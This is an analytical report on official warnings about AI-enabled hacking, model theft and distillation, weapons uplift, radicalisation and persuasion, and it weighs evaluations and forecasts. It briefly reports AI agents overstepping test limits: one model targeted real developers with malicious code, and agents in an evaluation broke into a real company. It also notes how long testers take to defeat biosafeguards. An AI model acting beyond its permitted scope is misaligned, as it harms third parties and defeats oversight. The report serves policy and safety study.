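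Ten attempts are too few for close comparisons. If a model succeeds in three out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). The difference between two successes and three is therefore not meaningful, and even the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

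A small improvement in reliability can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a model must succeed at each in turn. Its chance of finishing is then its chance of success at each step, raised to the power of 32. To finish three times in ten, it must succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time, and to finish six times in ten, about 98.4 per cent. This is one reason forecasters who extrapolate from partial attacks may be surprised by complete ones.

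The institute also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 at the first rate and about 94 at the second. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

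These estimates have obvious weaknesses, most of which the institute points out. Only six of its tasks take humans eight hours or more, and many of the human completion times are expert guesses rather than measurements. But the institute also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, which understates what the models can do. Even with the cap, Mythos completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the institute could no longer measure its upper limit. METR, a non-profit research group, has found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for general software work.

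The larger doubt is whether results from the ranges would carry over to a real company. The ranges have no staff watching for intruders and few of the usual defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. There are many weakly defended networks, as the NCSC's worry about a digital divide implies.

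The tests themselves have created risks. In summer 2026 a later model, Mythos 5, targeted real software developers during one of the institute's exercises, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One developer rejected malicious code submitted by the model, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute then searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour and began adding closer monitoring and network controls to future tests.

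### What British incident figures show

The NCSC's caseload is one place to look for a rise in serious attacks caused by AI. The agency's annual reviews counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the year to August 2025. In the year to 31 August 2026, according to Constantin, its incident team received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. The number of nationally significant incidents therefore fell by about 60 per cent in a year when AI models became much better at hacking.

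In 2024 the NCSC said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had managed to harness AI. This is a poor test. Applied to these figures, it would imply that attackers took up AI in 2025 and gave it up in 2026, which is implausible. Wars, arrests, the fortunes of particular criminal gangs and victims' willingness to report all affect the count, and 80 cases are few enough that one busy gang could noticeably change the total.

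Most successful attacks in the latest year still relied on familiar weaknesses. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a genuine account. This fits the NCSC's forecast that AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, but it would also fit AI having made hardly any difference, because phishing emails fall into the same category whether a person or a model wrote them. The gravest case was an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service, according to Constantin, whose account does not mention AI.

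There is clearer evidence on the use of AI to find software flaws. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that governments and companies hurried to install updates in late October 2026, after people working with AI discovered two critical vulnerabilities in a programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites. The same article says the NCSC expected AI to enhance existing tactics "rather than find brand new vulnerabilities", which seems at odds with those discoveries. The agency's 2025 wording was more careful. Its analysts doubted that AI would create new *kinds* of attack, but thought it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers to find new flaws.

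### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a forecast expressed as a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores close to 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Yardstick terms cover ranges, so the calculations here use the midpoint of each, which is 30 per cent for "unlikely" and 85 per cent for "highly likely".

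Three of the NCSC's judgements are specific enough to test. The first, made in 2024, was that attackers were unlikely to achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025. The public record for that year shows states and criminals using language models for research, translation and simple code, but contains no case of those advanced uses. The second, made in 2025, was that it was highly likely that skilled attackers would be using AI-enabled automation by 2027 to evade detection and work on a larger scale. Anthropic's report supports at least the part about scale. The third was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027.

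| Judgement | *p* | Outcome so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 0.30 | No (0) | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Skilled attackers using AI automation by 2027 | 0.85 | Yes (1) | (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 |
| Fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 | 0.30 | Not clearly (0) | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The average is (0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.09) ÷ 3 = 0.0675, much better than the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50 per cent.

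The result depends heavily on the judgement about fully automated attacks, which can only be scored provisionally. "To 2027" might mean until the start of that year or until its end. The operators in Anthropic's case took several important decisions themselves, so that campaign does not count as fully automated. The Mythos runs had no human help, but they began with access already in place and met no defenders. A harder case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the break-in that August. The NCSC's analysts were writing about attackers who use AI as a tool, and no hostile state or criminal was directing these agents. But a reader who cares about what AI can do unaided could reasonably say that the unlikely event had happened. The score for that judgement would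 then be (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, and the average would rise to 0.6025 ÷ 3, or about 0.20, which is barely better than always answering 50 per cent.

Three scores are too few to show whether the analysts are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. Showing that would take dozens of scored judgements. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30 per cent will score 0.09 in seven cases out of ten and 0.49 in the other three, for an average of 0.21. The score on any one such forecast therefore depends partly on luck, and a bad score doesn't prove incompetence.

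The NCSC has not made dozens of forecasts that can be scored, because most of its judgements are too vague. It judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, but checking this requires knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI, which can't be worked out from the incident figures. There is no measure of the "digital divide" or of "more vulnerable". The judgement about critical systems is also conditional on defences lagging, so if nothing went wrong, the analysts could say that defences had kept up. A "realistic possibility" is also close to an even chance. A forecast of 45 per cent gets a Brier score of about 0.20 if the event does not happen and 0.30 if it does, so neither outcome would be much evidence of the forecaster's skill.

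Other judgements are too safe to be informative. "Almost certainly" appears in five of the six key judgements of the 2025 assessment. One of the five is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, which is close to true by definition. If outsiders could score these judgements, they would make the analysts' record look better than it deserves. The judgements useful to a minister are those that could easily have gone the other way, and in these the NCSC has tended to be cautious about what AI would soon be able to do. Its 2024 judgement about movement inside networks proved too low within two years, and its 2025 judgement about full automation was in doubt after little more than a year.

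The 2026 forecast of a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure is an improvement because it names an event and a date. At a probability of 0.85, its Brier score will be (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 if it comes true and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it doesn't. People may still disagree about what counts. If criminals routinely use AI to write code, almost any ransomware could count as "AI-powered", and investigators can't always tell how a program was written. The NCSC's publicity was also less careful than its analysis. Its press release headline described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and omitted "highly likely".

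### "Not years, it is months"

In 2026 official warnings began to give the timescale in months. British ministers did so in an open letter in April, the month of the first Mythos results, passing on to the public a warning they had received from their advisers. By then the institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time.

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued their joint statement. It warned that risk assumptions can become outdated in months, but it also made a stronger claim. The agencies expected frontier AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Newspaper reports of a threat only months away were therefore closer to the text than the milder warning alone suggests. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the statement to mean that hacking abilities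 like those of the most advanced restricted models would be broadly available within the year. In the New Zealand NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), Catriona Robinson, who signed for New Zealand, told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents.

Unlike the NCSC's assessments, the sentence about the timeline gives no probability and describes no particular event. Models had already begun to transform some kinds of security work by June, so in one sense the forecast was true when the agencies made it. It was much bolder if it meant widespread damage within months.

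Sceptics object that such statements lend official authority to what AI companies say about their own products. A company gains if governments believe its model is powerful enough to be dangerous. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no secret sources and that much of their reasoning matched what outside experts had been saying for months. The agencies also depend on the companies for access. New Zealand's NCSC says it uses frontier models and works with their providers to understand the risks. All five agencies may be relying on the same few sources, as with shared intelligence.

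The best reply is that people outside the companies have tested the models. The institute designed and ran its own ranges, and published the failures along with the successes. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, addressed the objection in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits for flaws, into a single index. On this index Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, people who thought the two models equal were often looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners, or at benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum.

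Epoch AI was less convinced about Mythos's ability to find flaws than about its ability to exploit them. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to those looking for vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

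Independent evidence partly supports the companies' claims, indicating a large advance in exploiting flaws and a smaller or uncertain one in discovering them. This evidence is not perfectly independent, because Epoch AI's index includes some scores that Anthropic and OpenAI reported themselves. However, Mythos made some of its biggest gains on the institute's ranges, which Anthropic neither built nor marked.

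Whether dangerous abilities spread within months depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking tasks. It has since measured a smaller gap. If the old gap held, an open-weight equivalent of the April version of Mythos would appear between October 2026 and February 2027, which fits the Five Eyes timescale. The institute cautioned that its results do not show whether open-weight models will improve as suddenly as Mythos and GPT-5.5 did.

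Following the agencies' advice would have cost little even if their warning had proved false. They asked organisations to install updates promptly, limit access to important systems, retire obsolete technology and plan for a breach. CyberScoop remarked that security officials had been recommending much the same for decades. A company that followed this advice would be safer even if AI progress stopped. The argument is weaker for more expensive measures, such as replacing industrial equipment years before it wears out, and a minister would need a more definite forecast to justify them.

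Five months after the Five Eyes statement, the surge in attacks was still a prediction. In November Horne spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, The Straits Times reported. In December his agency made a stronger claim about the technology itself in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The agency's annual review for the year to August 2027 will be the first to cover a full year since the Five Eyes agencies gave a timescale of "months".

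## Warnings that hostile states will steal AI or use it to spy

Agencies often warn both that rival states want to take a country's AI knowledge and that they use AI to spy better, but either claim can be true without the other. A state may steal a model only to help its own companies sell a cheaper one. Spying with AI may not require theft, because a state can build its own models or sign up for somebody else's, as the Chinese group in the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude.

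The claims also differ in how much public evidence supports them. Companies can count suspicious accounts and prosecutors can take thieves to court, but what a foreign spy service gains from AI mostly stays secret.

### Canada's brief of 2021

In a brief completed in July 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, CSIS analysts warned that hostile states would steal AI and use it to spy. The brief was marked "CSIS Eyes Only", so they wrote it for colleagues, not directly for ministers. The Canadian Press requested it that October under the access-to-information law and reported on it 16 months later. CKPG Today ran the story as *China, Russia targeting Canada's artificial intelligence know-how, CSIS warns* (2023).

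The analysts expected China and Russia to "pursue Canada's AI through all available vectors", according to Global News' *China, Russia could target Canada's AI sector, spy agency warns*. The routes they listed were trade (including reverse-engineering exported products), state-sponsored investment, joint ventures, hacking, intelligence officers, disloyal insiders, and talent-spotting and recruitment. They thought much of this effort was aimed at universities and start-ups, which did most of Canada's AI research and formed a "permissive espionage environment".

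Several of these routes are legal. A foreign fund buying part of a Toronto start-up, or a foreign company hiring a professor, looks much the same whether or not a government is behind it. Universities can use the list to see what to watch for, but it doesn't show how often any of it happens, and the published extracts contain no cases or figures.

The brief's other concern was that adversaries would use AI for intelligence or military purposes against Canadians and their armed forces. The analysts argued that a country with more data could build better AI and so make better decisions faster, which would "determine the victor in the modern world". They said "confidently" that China had an advantage in the AI industry because it had a huge number of internet users, a government determined to collect data centrally, and data centres full of information from around the world, some of it illicit.

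That judgement now looks wrong, at least for the most capable models. In June 2026 American models held the top six places on a widely used index of coding ability, and Chinese developers were using middlemen to get access to them, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). Large stores of personal data may still be very valuable to a spy service, but that is a different advantage from having the best AI industry.

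### Weights, insiders and recruits

The most complete way to steal a model is to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief can then run the model on other computers, remove its safeguards with further training and avoid the cost of developing it. Hackers or insiders could take the weights, and both were on the Canadian list. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Five Eyes partners advised organisations that run AI systems to isolate the weights in tightly restricted storage.

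In the best-known prosecution for AI theft, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied files about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, while secretly working with technology companies in China. The verdict is better evidence than a warning because the defence could challenge the facts. But a conviction for economic espionage requires proof only that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, not that the government asked for anything.

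Public evidence is weaker on recruitment and investment. Dutch intelligence services have warned for years that foreign states also acquire knowledge through academic cooperation, investments and acquisitions, according to Ad Valvas, a news outlet at VU Amsterdam. In April 2026 the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) wrote in its annual report that the threat from Chinese theft of scientific and technological knowledge had "both broadened and deepened", according to Erasmus Magazine's *AIVD continues to warn about knowledge theft* (2026). The service's head, Simone Smit, wrote in the foreword that such activities threatened Dutch autonomy and Dutch companies' ability to innovate and earn money (AIVD 2026, in Dutch). She saw them as part of a wider attempt by China, and to a lesser extent Russia, to gain power in the world.

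The Dutch warning covers technology in general, not just AI. Its phrase "broadened and deepened" also compares the situation with earlier years, and readers can't check that comparison without access to the service's files.

China also appears to fear losing its experts. Founders, researchers and executives of Chinese AI start-ups now need official permission to travel abroad, the advocacy group Human Rights in China reported in its May digest (HRIC (2026)). The state already required this of officials, but extending the rule to private companies was new.

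### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model a great many questions, stores the answers, and trains a cheaper model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

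The White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo of 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory, which NSA (2026) announced the same day. The agencies named six companies, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* listed the allegations against each:

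| Company | American models | Allegation | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Organised campaigns | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT | Millions of exchanges, used for its Kimi models | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Distillation to improve its Qwen models | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, among others | Extraction of reasoning and training data; attempted manipulation of the tool | Not given |
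| StepFun | Not given | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens | By mid-2026 |

The agencies said the companies opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying details, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The Associated Press (2026) reported that teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. American companies usually hide this reasoning, which is valuable for training because it shows the steps as well as the result.

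Some of the evidence comes from the companies that own the models. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that campaigns to copy Claude had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. A busy programmer could reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account without copying anything, so volume alone is a poor way to identify offenders. Outsiders can't check these figures or Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

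China's Ministry of State Security provides better corroboration. The American agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", services that pass requests from China to American models. The ministry had published a notice about the same market three months earlier, on 8 June. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the ministry said customers could use the stations to get round limits on "official authorization" and connect directly to some overseas models. The ministry had no reason to help the American case, so its notice is good evidence that the market exists. It does not show that the six companies used the stations or trained models on what they obtained.

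Two of the agencies' other claims are harder to check. One is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which CyberScoop reported that the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns. But developers pre-train leading models on trillions of tokens, so even billions of copied tokens could not have replaced pre-training. They could matter much more in fine-tuning, where a little good material can change a model considerably. Nobody can tell from the number of tokens alone how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying.

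The agencies also judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Knowing about the campaigns is much less than directing them, and the public has not seen the evidence for either. Secret intelligence would add most to the companies' knowledge on this question, and readers have to rely on the agencies' word.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation was "a common practice" which American companies used too. The second answer defends the method without denying that anyone used it. Just Security accepts that distillation is often legitimate but objects to the fake accounts and the deliberate evasion of defences. It also argues that governments have their own reason to act, because the copied abilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services. If that happened, the theft would lead to better spying, but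 evidence that a company copied a model does not show that a spy service received it.

### What AI does for a spy service

Intelligence services have always collected more than they could read. AI can translate intercepted messages, sort stolen files and combine scattered records to find, for example, an official with large debts and access to secrets. In February 2025 Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, presented declassified parts of the service's outlook to 2030. He forecast that AI and growing pools of personal data online would enable espionage and foreign interference (Burgess (2025), in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*). He described foreign plots against people in Australia in some detail, but gave no case to support the forecast about AI. He said this kind of work charts broad trends and does not predict particular events.

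In GCHQ's first annual lecture, given at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, its director, Anne Keast-Butler, called China "a tech superpower with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities". She argued that AI's ability to extract value from data had made data a strategic asset, and added, "Others recognise that. China certainly does." She said Russia was "scaling up its daily hybrid activity" against Britain and Europe, with targets including infrastructure, supply chains and democratic processes, and that GCHQ was disrupting Russian attempts to smuggle Western technology. The full text of the lecture is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

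She did not describe any Chinese or Russian operation that used AI to gather intelligence. Her most specific remarks about AI in espionage concerned GCHQ itself, which uses frontier AI to improve algorithms, translate languages and "find needles in haystacks faster than ever before". This is indirect evidence about rivals, because if the technology helps GCHQ, it should also help a Chinese service with plenty of data and capable models of its own. The inference is sound, but it does not show how far that service has progressed.

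The Washington Examiner opinion piece *British GCHQ spy chief appeases China's aggression* (2026) accused Keast-Butler of sparing China criticism under pressure from the government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, who wanted Chinese investment. The charge is overstated, because although she spent longer on Russia's hostile acts, she also spoke of "China's widespread cyber operations".

There are a few documented leads outside the speeches. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) reports that leaked technical papers appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support them. He also describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to look for software flaws and had found several zero-days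 in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They may have had no connection with the state, and a company that sees only their prompts would struggle to tell whether they did.

Some agencies warn that foreign chatbots could be used to collect information. In July 2025 the Czech cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's products, partly because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the authorities. Masaryk University's *Warning* (2025) told staff and students that this was a precaution and not a response to a specific incident. Earlier that year two academic experts confirmed that code in DeepSeek's login system had links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. One of them saw no data being transferred in his tests, though he thought the connection was probably active for some users (Fortune,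 2025). The Czech argument does not depend on evidence of spying, because a user who types a secret into a foreign service has already given it to a company that may have to share it with the authorities.

Not all European services put espionage first when they write about AI. The security service of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, gave AI its own chapter for the first time in its annual report, the *Verfassungsschutzbericht des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen 2025*. In the foreword, the state's interior minister, Herbert Reul, whose ministry published the report, linked AI to deepfakes and the strain on democracy.

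### China's warnings about foreign AI

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service and secret police, has warned the public about AI since at least November 2023, when it named ChatGPT as an example of technology that "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape" (Vanessa Cai, South China Morning Post). In July 2025 the ministry called misused AI a "hidden weapon" that malicious actors could use to steal sensitive data and spread disinformation (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025)). The next month it warned that false information and biased viewpoints had contaminated the sources of training data on which AI systems depend (Zou (2025), *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*).

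In its notice on transfer stations, the ministry warned that operators might keep customers' data without proper encryption, sell it, install backdoors on developers' devices, or charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. It advised developers to use authorised platforms. Its stated concern was data leaving China, not Chinese companies copying American models.

The minister, Chen Yixin, set out the fullest version of the warning in September 2026, in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. Chen is both a minister and the head of the intelligence service, so China does not separate informing from deciding as the Five Eyes countries do. He told readers to treat innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig, 2026).

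Chen put the threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first on his list of six risks. Political security here includes the Communist Party's hold on power, so Chen counted political rumours produced with AI as a security threat. He also warned that AI-powered web crawlers, data mining and profiling could help foreign intelligence agencies collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He accused countries with a lead in AI of invoking national security to control technology and "monopolize" standards, whereas Western agencies describe China's access to the same technology as the danger.

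Chen's account of hacking resembles that of the Five Eyes agencies. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find flaws and build malicious software, with serious risks for China's infrastructure. As Martin notes, Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own cyber operations. His warning about foreign espionage and Keast-Butler's remarks about China are both plausible because intelligence services with such tools would be expected to use them, but he offered no more public proof than she did.

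### Open research and foreign scientists

Critics object that these warnings can damage the research they are meant to protect. AI researchers have long published their methods and worked in international teams. If officials describe universities as a "permissive espionage environment", researchers may respond by publishing less and treating colleagues from certain countries as suspects.

From 2018 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also pursued academics over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. Some cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in January 2022, and the department ended the programme the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended it, said he had found no sign of bias in its decisions,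 but that grouping the cases under one label had fed a harmful perception of bias. This is a partial defence at best, because even a false perception of bias can drive scientists out of the country.

In the advisory on distillation, the agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, without telling them. The Next Web objected that every wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. A researcher who sends a model thousands of systematic questions to study its errors could easily look like a copier. The agencies said companies should inform legitimate researchers, but this works only if the companies can already identify them.

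Agencies also reply that theft itself damages research, as Smit argued about Dutch companies, and that they are not asking countries to close themselves off. Keast-Butler said that shutting out foreign technology "doesn't work", and called for Britain to manage supply chains and data carefully while still using the world's best technology. Burgess described members of diaspora communities mainly as people whom foreign governments threaten and pressure into informing on others, and urged them to ask for help.

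These replies are most convincing when a warning is about conduct, such as opening thousands of false accounts or copying an employer's files, because an innocent person can avoid the conduct or explain it. They are much less convincing when a doctoral student is suspected only because of nationality. Canada's 2021 list included talent spotting, and a university that wants to act on that entry has little to judge by except where people come from and whom they know.

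## Warnings about weapons, terrorism and manipulation of opinion

Agencies also warn that AI will help people make chemical and biological weapons, recruit and plan for terrorism, and manipulate public opinion. There are fewer public cases of these uses than of hacking and theft, so much of the best evidence comes from experiments with volunteers.

Analysts in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat covered all three subjects in May 2023 in a two-page chart, the *AI Risk Inventory*. The Secretariat is part of the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The chart was unclassified but for official use only, and became public in September 2024 through the Foreign Interference Commission (2024), an inquiry into foreign meddling in Canadian democracy. The analysts judged that states, extremists or criminals would "almost certainly" use AI for five purposes: creating and spreading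 weapons, watching and targeting people, strengthening armed forces, cyberattack, and disinformation.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Canadian analysts wrote that AI tools could find and assemble high-risk information about making dangerous substances, and help someone obtain components. More specialised tools might give small groups abilities that previously only states had. But the analysts added that AI "may not help a threat actor overcome all barriers".

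That caveat is much less alarming than "almost certainly". The two are compatible because the main judgement would arguably be true even if just one extremist tried to design a weapon with a chatbot and failed. A minister needs to know how many of the barriers AI removes.

That October, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* listed the main barriers for an attacker: obtaining components, manufacturing equipment and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and can't easily write down. A chatbot might make up for some missing skill by answering questions while a person works, but it can't supply equipment.

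Models do very well on written tasks about laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. On questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, human experts scored about 44 per cent and the best models scored a little over 80 per cent. The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

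Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeed. If one person in ten would succeed with the internet alone, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 4.7 gives 4.7 to 9, a success rate of about 34 per cent. If half would succeed anyway, the rate rises to about 82 per cent. Both gains are large, but they are gains in writing instructions that somebody still has to carry out.

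A trial in summer 2025 tested that last step. One of the researchers wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether this would help a beginner in the laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either language models or only the internet during eight weeks of laboratory work. The models did not substantially increase the number who completed the complex procedures. The best estimate was that the models made success on the tasks about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they may have made no difference or even made success less likely.

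AISI reports more worrying results from its internal studies, in which novices with a model managed hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work. The Active Site trial is a better guide to what models could do for novices in mid-2025, but not to what the models of late 2026 can do. It also did not cover people with some scientific training, who are better able to notice when a model is wrong.

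The institute's testers can still get round developers' safeguards, but it is becoming harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's protection against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat that of another model released six months later. Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that leaving certain data out of training was an effective protection for open-weight models that work with proteins, which are among the specialised tools that the Canadians had worried about. However, further training by a user might undo that protection.

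### Terrorism and radicalisation

In his February 2025 outlook, Burgess, who heads the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), also linked AI to the radicalisation of teenagers. He said that "AI-fuelled algorithms" would make it easier for extremist material to reach "vulnerable adolescent minds". These algorithms choose what a person sees next on a social media site. A boy who watches one violent video is shown another, and doesn't need to look for a group to join. The algorithms differ from a chatbot that argues for a cause or helps to plan an attack, and sites were using them to recommend videos long before ChatGPT.

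Burgess said that almost all the potential terrorist matters ASIO investigated in 2024 involved minors. Among minors in its counter-terrorism caseload since 2013, the median age when first investigated was 15, and about 85 per cent were male. These figures show that the problem exists, but he gave none on the algorithms. His warning about AI's part in the problem was a forecast that depended on technology continuing on its current path.

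In October 2026 Sandra Booth of the Australian Federal Police made a stronger claim to a parliamentary inquiry. She said that radicalising or manipulating someone online used to take months or years and now sometimes took days, according to Xinhua's *AI driving acceleration of online radicalization* (2026). She attributed the change to AI, a growing "grievance generation", young people's search for purpose and belonging, and the sophistication of online networks. But Burgess had described almost the same change 20 months earlier, from months and years to "days and weeks", without attributing it to AI. The acceleration may be real, but neither official offered a way to separate AI's effect from that of other causes. An agency could do so by comparing how quickly people were radicalised in cases with and without heavy use of AI.

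ASIO raised Australia's terrorism threat level to "probable" in August 2024, and it was still at that level when Burgess gave his next outlook in June 2026, according to FBC News' *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (2026). Burgess said the level did not capture the "concurrent, cascading and compounding threats" facing the country. The preceding year had included online radicalisation, arson against Jewish businesses and a mass shooting.

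Attackers or suspects have used chatbots in some documented cases. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. At his sentencing in 2023, the court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot "girlfriend" that encouraged him. In January 2025 police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reports that police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 whom they suspected of planning a school attack out of extremist beliefs. The police alleged that AI might have played a part in the planning.

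These cases show that people contemplating violence turn to chatbots, as they once turned to search engines, but not that an attack would have failed without one. Burgess said that the greatest terrorist threat in Australia remained a lone actor with an easily obtained weapon. Such a person needs little technical instruction, so encouragement may matter more, as it perhaps did for Chail. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) predicts that AI will not transform terrorism overnight, but will make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier while also strengthening counter-terrorism tools.

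### Manipulation of opinion

In April 2024 Burgess told Australia's National Press Club that AI would let foreign intelligence services run "more prolific, or credible, and more effective disinformation campaigns", The Canberra Times reported. The Canadian analysts had written a year earlier that such campaigns might reach more people and influence them more, and that widespread deception would likely damage trust in institutions.

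The total effect of a campaign depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes each person's opinion. Two experiments published in 2026 help separate these factors.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much one conversation can change a person's opinion. Several of them work at the AI Security Institute. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

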